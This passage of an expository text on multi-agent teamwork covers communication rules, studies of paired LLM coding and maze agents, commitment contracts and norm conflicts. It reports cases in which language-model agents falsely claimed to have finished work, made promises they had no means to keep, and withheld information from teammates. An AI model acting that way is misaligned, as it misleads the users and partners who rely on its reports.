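If Ben is at home, δ is 0.4 and C_n is 5, then the left side is 3.6 and the right side is 4, so Ada shouldn't send a definite message. In such cases, STEAM also lets an agent warn the team of a threat to the task. A warning causes no nuisance but is less useful than a definite message. If it is worth 1 less, the total loss from a warning is 2, compared with an expected loss of 3.6 from silence. Ada should therefore text Ben that the table may be bolted down.

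Under the rule, an agent weighs losses and benefits to the whole team. An agent that weighed only its own would never accept a loss of 1 to spare its partner a loss of 10. Jennings's selfish programs behaved this way.

Tambe compared teams that followed the rule with "cautious" teams that always communicated and "reckless" teams that communicated only when the stakes were high. The cautious teams sent at least 10 to 20 times as many messages, and in one mission Tambe couldn't run them in real time with more than six helicopters. In the same mission, a reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position. In another mission, a reckless team managed with only one or two messages, fewer than the team that followed the rule, but it went wrong when some helicopters arrived late. Teams that followed the rule adapted to such changes. For instance, their pilots began to report waypoints when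 visibility was poor.

All these pilots ran the same teamwork rules and exchanged messages in a fixed format, so any message that arrived was understood. Agents that talk in ordinary language can't assume this. If Ben takes in a message only with probability r, the condition becomes r × τ × C_mt > C_c. When Ben is at home, Ada's message is worth sending if r is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. Below that, she would do better not to send it, or to find another way to reach him.

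### Coding agents that work in pairs

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents on 652 programming tasks. In each task, two agents add different features to the same program. Each agent works on its own copy and can't see its partner's, but can message its partner at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and test both features. The features are always compatible, but in 77 per cent of the tasks the reference solutions conflict and have to be reconciled.

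Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 per cent of the tasks. A single agent adding both features succeeded about twice as often. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. This reduced merge conflicts for most of the models, but none succeeded significantly more often than when it could not send messages. The timing of messages seemed to matter. Conflicts occurred in 29.4 per cent of runs in which an agent set out a plan in its first turn, and in 51.5 per cent of the others. Agents that plan early may also be better in other ways, but the difference appeared at seven of eight levels of difficulty. Many other messages only repeated the agent's status. STEAM's rule would have stopped these,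 because τ is close to zero when the partner already knows the status.

To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs and gave each a main cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong expectations about the partner** | 42% | An agent heard where its partner would add some code, then worked as if that code wouldn't exist |
| **Broken commitments** | 32% | An agent promised to add a check and later reported that it had, but the merged program didn't contain it |
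| **Failed communication** | 26% | An agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer |

These shares stand for 21, 16 and 13 runs, so a larger sample might put the causes in a different order.

Khatua and colleagues suggest that models learn in training to distrust claims they can't check, which would explain why they ignore a partner whose work they can't see. They didn't test this idea. Successful pairs tended to make their commitments more specific, such as by naming the exact lines each would edit or by both confirming how they had divided the work.

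More recent models have done better on the benchmark, but two agents working together could still complete fewer tasks than one. *Relic* (2026) compared a single agent with pairs of agents on 47 of the tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6. The single agent completed 26, and two ordinary partners completed 13. Anthropic has since released stronger models, and the gap may be different for them.

*CoCoBench* (2026) tested planning for simulated physical tasks on models including the newer Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate fell more gently as teams grew, from 48.8 per cent with two agents to 43.1 per cent with four. Communication helped, but only partly made up for the lack of a single planner with everyone's information.

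### When every part is right and the whole is wrong

Khatua and colleagues describe a failed run in which two agents agreed on who would edit which lines. Their changes merged without conflict, but the combined program failed because the agents had never discussed what values their code should use for certain parameters. This helps to explain why messages could prevent merge conflicts without raising the success rate.

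The porters could fail in the same way. Suppose Ada takes the legs off the table so that it will fit through the door on its side, while Ben fetches a trolley that can carry it only when it stands on its legs. Both have prepared sensibly, but they are no closer to getting the table out.

Aldewereld and colleagues derive individual obligations from a group obligation, but the results are reliable only if the axioms connecting the two are complete. A complete axiom is easy to write for lifting a table, which goes up exactly when both ends do, but nobody has a complete list of the ways two changes to a program can affect each other.

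Under Levesque and colleagues' account, Ada is committed to getting the table out, so she hasn't finished when she has taken off the legs. This commitment helps only if someone can see how the parts fit together. In *CooperBench*, each agent had only its own copy of the program, and neither had the tests that would decide the result. A pair could reduce the risk that their parts won't fit by combining them in a trial version early, or by making one agent responsible for checking the combined result.

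### Who should speak first

Language models also misunderstand each other in much simpler tasks. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on small mazes. Two agents each saw about half of the squares and had to agree on every move. Almost every model completed less of the shortest route when paired with a copy of itself than when it worked alone with both halves of the map.

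In one run, an agent based on Grok 3 gave positions as row and column, and its partner read them as column and row. The start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), mean the same either way, so the misunderstanding wasn't obvious. Two such agents could sincerely agree to move to (1, 2) but mean different squares. They would then lack mutual belief despite agreeing on the same words, because mutual belief requires them to believe the same thing.

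The order in which agents spoke also made a difference when a strong model worked with a weaker one:

| Pair | Score |
|---|---|
| **Two copies of o3** | 0.88 |
| **o3 and GPT-4.1 mini, o3 begins** | 0.77 |
| **o3 and GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 mini begins** | 0.62 |
| **Two copies of GPT-4.1 mini** | 0.39 |

When o3 began, it explained its coordinates, listed the squares it could see and asked about the rest. GPT-4.1 mini might begin by just suggesting a move to the right. In one run that GPT-4.1 mini began this way, o3 partly copied its style and planned only a step or two at a time.

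In a further test, o3 sent only the opening message, and a second copy of GPT-4.1 mini then replaced it. The two copies still did substantially better than two copies of GPT-4.1 mini working without o3's message. When o3 wrote the message, it had seen only its own half of the map, so it couldn't have revealed the route. It helped less when it joined after two weaker agents had already been talking for a while. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may need less help with a maze. But the result fits the finding that coding agents had fewer conflicts when one of them began with a plan.

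### Promises without the means to keep them

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies promises that an agent already has no way to keep when it makes them. The agent may lack the necessary tool, or the promise may depend on someone it can't instruct, as when it says a colleague will call back. The agent may also not be running at the right time. For example, a chatbot that promises to remind someone tomorrow may not run again until that person writes to it.

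Researchers gave models 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and other later actions. In the basic setting, the models had no tools and no information about when they would run. Four small open-weight models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, made an empty promise or falsely claimed to have done the job in 45.9 per cent of their replies. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4 per cent, although it also graded the replies, including its own. When a suitable tool was available, every model sometimes promised to act but did not use it.

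When the small models had no way to do what the user asked, telling them when they would run nearly halved their failures. When they had a scheduling tool, telling them this made no difference. Stricter instructions to use the tool or refuse removed most failures, but made the models turn down more requests they could have met. A program that checked each reply and had the model rewrite any it flagged worked better.

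The promises in this study were made to users, not partners, but a team depends on similar ones. If Ben has agreed to phone Ada when he finds a problem, and he has no phone, she will take his silence as good news. Similarly, a software agent that runs only when it receives a message can't keep a promise to send the first message. Two such agents could wait for each other indefinitely unless something else starts one of them.

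### Which part of a joint commitment fails

The theory of joint intentions covers some of these failures better than others:

| Failure | Nearest clause | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| **An agent finds that the goal is impossible and stops without telling anyone** | A member must try to make this belief mutual | Good |
| **An agent doesn't do what it promised** | A member must keep the goal until the commitment ends | Good if it has given up, poor if it wrongly thinks it has finished |
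| **An agent ignores what its partner said it would do** | The members mutually believe that they share the goal | Poor, because it can believe this and still forget the partner's work |
| **An agent doesn't answer a question about the plan** | A member must try to make certain beliefs mutual | Poor, because this covers only beliefs that end the commitment |
| **An agent promises something it has no means to do** | A member must not believe that the goal is impossible | Poor, because it may sincerely think that it can |
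| **The parts don't fit together** | None | The definition doesn't mention a plan |

SharedPlans explain the planning failures better, because members of a SharedPlan must agree on a method and intend that the others succeed. So Ben should answer when Ada asks which door he prefers, even if nothing has gone wrong.

The coding agent that reported a missing check as complete is a harder case for the theory. If it believed it had added the check, it did what a joint persistent goal requires by telling its partner the job was done. The partner relied on the report, so the duty to inform spread a false belief instead of correcting it. A convention could prevent this by requiring an agent that reports a change to send the code it has written. Jennings's procedure has a similar weakness, because a team can repair a badly done step only after it notices the mistake.

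### What protocols and stronger models can repair

Agents may fail to share information because they can't do the task well or because they don't try to help. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) separates these causes in a setting where sharing neither harms nor benefits the sender. The researchers told the agents to maximise the group's revenue, but several widely used models still withheld information. The same models performed almost perfectly when sharing was automatic. An explicit procedure improved the results of models that had trouble with the task, and a small bonus for sending information improved those of models that understood the task but withheld information.

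Ben may therefore need a checklist or a reason to care, depending on why he didn't phone. A contract can give him a reason to care. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, agents with their own interests cooperated better under contracts than through ordinary trading, and best when they could turn a contract into a formal program. Such a program can hold agents to the terms only if they have specified them well.

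The way a team is organised can also make up for some of what it loses by dividing the work. On the same 47 coding tasks, two Claude Opus 4.6 agents organised by *Relic* completed 28, more than twice as many as the ordinary partners. They also completed two more than the single agent, but that difference could easily be chance. On 469 valid tasks from the full benchmark, the organised pairs completed 79.1 per cent. The best earlier results were 59.1 per cent for two equal partners and 74.4 per cent for a team with a leader, but these comparisons are weaker evidence about organisation because the systems may also differ in other ways.

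Stronger models made fewer empty promises and generally did better in the mazes, but they don't always keep their partners informed. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested whether agents would coordinate through a shared store of notes when nobody told them to. Agents based on GPT-6 Astra did so in all 50 of their trials, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano did so in 45 of 49. Claude Sonnet 5 managed it in 2 of 50 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none of 50, while the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in all 40 of its trials. (The two Claude models ran with different settings for how much effort to spend.)

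The main difference was whether the agents wrote anything in the store, rather than whether they used what they read there. It also mattered whether they checked the store again after their partner had written in it. A team could require each agent to write down what it is going to do before it starts and to check for new notes before it finishes.

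## When a better offer or another duty conflicts with the joint plan

Suppose Ada has agreed to move a piano with Ben this evening, and a caterer then offers her more money to work at the same time. The plan is still sound and Ben still expects her, but she can't do both jobs. Computer scientists call this problem intention reconciliation, because a rational agent can't keep two conflicting intentions.

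*Intention Reconciliation in the Context of Teamwork* (Sullivan, Glass and colleagues, 1999) gives the example of a student who has planned to upgrade an operating system and then gets an offer from a friend of a ticket to a lecture by a Nobel Prize winner. If the computer is the student's own, only the student's schedule matters. If the upgrade is part of a team's work on the university's computers, the student must also consider what the team will lose and how it will react.

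### A team with tempting offers

SPIRE is a simulation for studying how agents choose between a team task and a better outside offer. In it, a team repeats the same week of work 52 times. In the first experiments, 12 agents shared 400 tasks a week, each worth between 5 and 100. They also received 250 to 350 outside offers a week, worth 95 more than the tasks on average. Every offer clashed with a task. If an agent took the offer, a colleague did the task instead, provided one was free. The team split the cost of each departure equally, which was about 109, plus four times the task's value if nobody was free.

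These settings create a conflict between what is good for one agent and what is good for all of them. The table shows the effect of leaving a task of average value (52.5) for an offer of average value (147.5).

| | A colleague is free | Nobody is free |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaver's gain before the team's costs** | 95 | 95 |
| **Leaver's share of those costs** | 9 | 27 |
| **Leaver's net gain** | 86 | 68 |
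| **Change in all the agents' income together** | +38 | −224 |

When leaving had no effect on an agent's later work, agents left more than 90 per cent of the time. The team's income from its tasks was about −2.7, on a scale where doing every assigned task earns 1. Average individual income was also negative, even with the outside offers included. Each agent had considered its share of the cost of its own departures, but it also had to pay its share of the cost of everyone else's.

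The researchers then gave the most valuable tasks to the agents with the best records. When they assigned at least ten tasks per agent this way, individual agents earned slightly more than they would have by doing all their original tasks. Agents still left sometimes, but much less often.

### Making an agent's record count

In *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation* (2002), Grosz, Kraus and colleagues compared this ranking policy with one that cuts the pay of unreliable agents. They used 60 agents, each with about 33 tasks and 10 outside offers a week.

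Under the ranking policy, an agent with score s starts the next week with a score of

0.5s − d − 5D

where d is the number of tasks it left to a colleague and D the number it left undone. The agent with the highest score gets the ten most valuable tasks, the next agent gets the next ten, and so on. The scheduler assigns the rest at random.

Under the discount policy, all tasks are assigned at random, but ten of each agent's tasks pay less if its record is bad. Here a higher score x is worse, and the agent keeps this share of the pay:

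1.04 / (1 + e^((x − 5)/1.5))

An agent that leaves one task a week to a colleague ends up with a score of about 2 and keeps 92 per cent, while one that leaves four ends up with about 8 and keeps only 12 per cent. Another cut, usually smaller, depends on the whole team's record.

To decide whether to leave, an agent estimates how much income it would lose next week and multiplies this by δ/(1 − δ), where δ measures how much it cares about the future. Suppose it would gain 90 now and lose 60 next week. If δ is 0.8, the multiplier is 4, so the future loss counts as 240 and the agent stays. If δ is 0.4, the loss counts as only 40 and the agent leaves.

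An agent may also care about seeing itself as a reliable partner. Glass and Grosz (2003), in *Socially Conscious Decision-Making*, represent this with "brownie points", which an agent awards itself. If it keeps a task worth β and rejects an offer worth γ, it gains γ/β points. If it takes the offer instead, it loses β²/γ. An agent that keeps a task worth 50 and rejects an offer worth 150 therefore gains 3 points, while one that accepts the offer loses about 17. The points don't directly affect income, but a weight between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent values them relative to income.

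The more weight agents gave to these points, the more the team earned from its own tasks. But when agents had many tasks, their total income, including outside offers, was highest at a weight of about 0.3. Above that, they turned down offers worth more than the team would have lost. With fewer tasks, more colleagues were free to step in, and total income seemed to be highest when agents gave the points no weight.

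Grosz and colleagues looked for the settings that gave individuals the highest average income when all agents were alike. These were a δ of 0.4 and a weight of 0.1 on brownie points under the ranking policy, and a δ of 0.85 and no weight on the points under the discount policy. With these settings, teams tended to earn more from their tasks under the discount policy, and individuals somewhat more under the ranking policy. The comparison is a little unfair to the discount policy because the simulation discards the pay that policy deducts.

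The discount policy performed better when offers became more common. The table shows how often an agent received an offer when no colleague was free to take the agent's place.

| Offers as a share of tasks | Ranking policy | Discount policy |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| **30%** | 5.15% | 1.98% |
| **50%** | 25.45% | 3.79% |
| **75%** | 47.81% | 5.56% |

Individual income rose under the ranking policy until offers reached 30 per cent of tasks, then fell as the team ran out of replacements. Under the discount policy, agents became more cautious and individual income rose slightly throughout. The team's income from its own tasks fell under both policies.

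Agents that care less about the team can take advantage of those that care more. In *Intention Reconciliation by Collaborative Agents* (Sullivan, Grosz and Kraus, 2000), agents with a δ of 0.8 earned more than colleagues with a δ of 0.95, who kept the shared costs low by rarely leaving. But when all the agents had a δ of 0.95, they earned less individually than when all had a δ of 0.8, because they turned down too many good offers.

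The same study suggested that free riders might earn less than other agents when offers were rare. With offers at 10 per cent of tasks, a minority that ignored brownie points earned 0.935, while the others earned 0.950. In the 2002 experiments, however, with offers at 30 per cent, the less responsible agents again earned slightly more. Grosz and colleagues concluded that the responsible agents in the earlier test had done well only because their settings suited a low rate of offers. But even the free riders earned less when there were more of them.

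SPIRE probably understates the harm of leaving a joint action, because each task in SPIRE can be done by one agent alone. When Ada and Ben have to move a piano together, Ben can't move his end if Ada doesn't come. Penalties based on an agent's record also deter agents less when a partnership is about to end. When Glass and Grosz's agents knew which week would be the last, they abandoned nearly three times as many tasks that week as agents that didn't know.

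### Contracts with a leaving fee

An immediate payment works even on the last day. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) studies contracts that either party may leave by paying the other a fee agreed in advance. A contract could instead list the events that release each party, but nobody can foresee them all, and people may lie about events that only they can observe. With a fee, Ben doesn't need to check whether the caterer's offer is real.

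In one of their examples, restated here as a removal job, a customer who waits will find another mover for between £0 and £100, and a mover who waits will find another job paying between £0 and £110. All amounts in each range are equally likely, so by waiting the customer would pay £50 on average and the mover would earn £55. No binding price can therefore make both better off than waiting.

Now suppose they agree on £52.50, but the customer may cancel by paying the mover £30, and the mover may cancel by paying the customer £20. The customer then pays £45.80 on average and the mover earns £61.70 on average, so both do better than if they had waited. Either can leave for an unusually good alternative, and the fee compensates the other party.

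People are slower to leave a contract when the other party might leave instead. The mover, who has to decide first, stays unless another job pays more than about £87, although any job that pays more than £72.50, the price plus the fee, would seem worth leaving for. The mover holds out for more because there is a 22.5 per cent chance that the customer will cancel, which would free the mover and bring in £30. Some contracts survive even though both parties would be better off if one of them paid to leave. Sandholm and Lesser prove that contracts with fees can still be better for both parties than any binding contract.

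### Setting the fee

For the piano, suppose Ada and Ben will earn £30 each. If Ada leaves, there is a 60 per cent chance that Ben can find a replacement, who will want £40. Ben would have to pay the extra £10. (The replacement would give up other work worth £40, so she neither gains nor loses.) If he finds nobody, he loses his £30. The hall can wait until tomorrow at no cost. Ben's expected loss is therefore

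0.6 × £10 + 0.4 × £30 = £18

In general, if r is the chance of finding a replacement, k the others' loss if they find one and L their loss if they don't, the fee should be

F = rk + (1 − r)L

Ada leaves if her extra earnings exceed the fee. Her leaving raises the total if those extra earnings exceed the others' expected loss. The two conditions are the same when the fee equals that loss. With a fee of £18, she leaves for any job that pays more than £48.

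| The caterer offers | Change in the total if Ada leaves | £5 fee | £18 fee | £30 fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **£40** | −£8 | Leaves | Stays | Stays |
| **£55** | +£7 | Leaves | Leaves | Stays |
| **£70** | +£22 | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |

If the fee is too high or too low, they can still bargain. With a £30 fee and a £55 offer, Ada could pay Ben £20 to release her, and both would gain. With a £5 fee and a £40 offer, Ben could pay her £8 to stay, but such payments would give her a reason to invent offers.

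The fee should rise as the job approaches, because a replacement becomes harder to find. If Ben has a 90 per cent chance of finding a replacement in the morning and a 20 per cent chance an hour before the job, the right fee rises from £12 to £26. Rising fees also stop agents from endlessly leaving contracts and making new ones, which is why Sandholm and Lesser recommend them.

Ada could instead pay Ben's actual loss, which is £10 if he finds a replacement and £30 if he doesn't. She would then have a reason to help him look, but he would have less reason to look himself. A fixed fee would give Ben more reason to look and Ada less reason to help. Ben probably knows more porters who are free tonight, or can at least wait by the piano and ask, so the fixed fee seems better here.

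In SPIRE, dividing the costs equally works like a fee that is much too low, because a leaver in a team of 12 pays only a twelfth of the team's cost. Grosz and colleagues considered charging the leaver the full cost, but expected this to stop agents from leaving almost entirely. The full cost can be too high a fee when a colleague is free to take over the task. In the average case of this kind, the leaver would lose 14 by leaving, although leaving would raise the agents' total income by 38. The fee should account for the colleague's pay for the task.

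### When to reconsider

Even with the right fee, Ada shouldn't calculate whether each new offer is worth leaving for. Suppose each calculation takes £1 worth of her time, and one offer in twenty would leave her £12 better off after the fee. Checking an offer then gains her 60p on average, which is less than the £1 it costs. She can use a simpler test, such as ignoring any job that pays less than £48.

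Ada is also a less attractive partner if she often reconsiders. In the earlier version of the piano job, Ben would come only if he was at least 75 per cent sure that Ada would. If she expects four offers before the job, and each has a 10 per cent chance of tempting her away, there is only a 66 per cent chance that she will come. If a fee halves the chance that each offer tempts her, this rises to 81 per cent. Ada may therefore gain from a fee that she might have to pay, because without it Ben would not agree to the job.

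This argument about new offers is much weaker when the job itself has changed. Wooldridge and Jennings require cooperating agents to respond to changes that affect their plans. Suppose the goods lift breaks down, so the piano has to go down four flights of stairs, and neither porter now thinks the job is worth £30. If the contract still sets an £18 cancellation fee, each may wait for the other to cancel, and they may end up carrying a piano that neither wants to move. They should discuss it and either cancel without a fee or ask the hall for more money.

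### When the plan would break a rule

Suppose Ben and Ada agree to leave the table in a corridor for ten minutes, and the house rule requires Ada to clear the stage by six. Ada then remembers that a fire rule forbids leaving the table in the corridor.

*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) reviews several designs for agents in such situations. In one, called BOID, an agent ranks its obligations, intentions and desires in a fixed order. If Ada puts obligations first, she rejects the corridor. But this ranking doesn't settle a conflict between two obligations, so she also needs to know whether the fire rule outranks the six o'clock deadline.

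An agent in the NoA design removes forbidden actions from its options. This is safe if another plan remains, but if every plan breaks some rule, the agent has no plan left to follow. In Nu-BDI, an agent notes which steps of each plan would break a rule and chooses the plan that breaks the rules least. Ada could then miss the deadline by ten minutes rather than block a fire exit.

Other agents compare the expected utility of obeying and disobeying a rule, including the chance of getting caught. If Ada would earn £30 by blocking the corridor and has a 10 per cent chance of a £100 fine, her expected fine is only £10, so she might block it. This calculation omits the harm to people who might need the corridor to escape. A fixed ranking seems better for rules that protect others from serious harm, but comparing expected utility is reasonable for a rule about scuffed walls.

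Whatever method Ada uses, Ben doesn't know the result until she tells him. What else she owes him depends on her response:

| Ada's response | When it makes sense | What she owes Ben |
|---|---|---|
| **Follow the more important rule** | They can't obey both, and there is no time to talk | An immediate warning, and an explanation afterwards |
| **Renegotiate the plan** | Another route or time might satisfy both rules | A workable proposal, and her help with the parts they still agree on |
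| **Refuse openly** | Ben insists on using the corridor | Her reason, early enough for him to change the plan, and her help with any lawful alternative |
| **Leave the team** | Ben won't accept a lawful plan | Clear notice, and a safe moment to stop |

She should usually try to renegotiate first, because a different route may solve the problem without anyone breaking a promise. Under Grosz and Hunsberger's rule, changing the route takes a group decision, but Ben has no right to make her break the fire rule while they decide.

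Ada shouldn't have to pay Ben the usual leaving fee for refusing. Ben could have earned the money from that plan only by breaking the rule, so she has no duty to replace it. She may owe him something if she knew about the rule when she agreed to the plan and said nothing, because he may have turned down other work.

Whether refusing or leaving prevents a breach of the rule depends on who else is available. If only Ada and Ben can carry the table, her refusal keeps it out of the corridor. If Cleo can take her place, Ada can leave with a clear conscience, but the exit may still be blocked, so she should tell the head porter. The house rule still binds her too, so she should look for a lawful way to help clear the stage.

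### When two groups need the same agent

Grosz and colleagues left conflicts between several group activities for later research. Suppose the porters need Ada for the table at half past five, and the first-aid team needs her at the same time. She should first ask whether either group can change its time. If neither can, she could compare what each would lose without her:

| | Loss if the job fails | Chance of a replacement | Expected loss without Ada |
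|---|---|---|---|
| **Moving the table** | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| **First aid** | 40 | 20% | 32 |

Ada should join the first-aid team because the porters can probably replace her, even though failing to move the table would be worse. This assumes, for simplicity, that replacing her causes no loss. The comparison works only if the groups measure their losses on the same scale. If they disagree about the scale, someone with authority over both groups should decide, since Ada may favour the group she likes better.

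She should warn the porters as soon as she knows about the clash and help them find Cleo. If she promised the same hour to both groups, she should also pay for the trouble she causes. But if she couldn't refuse the first-aid duty, charging her a fee would not improve her choice, and the hall should bear the cost because it made both claims on her. The hall could also write an exception into its rules. In an example by Yan and colleagues, an agent that fails to meet an obligation is fined unless it is dealing with an emergency.
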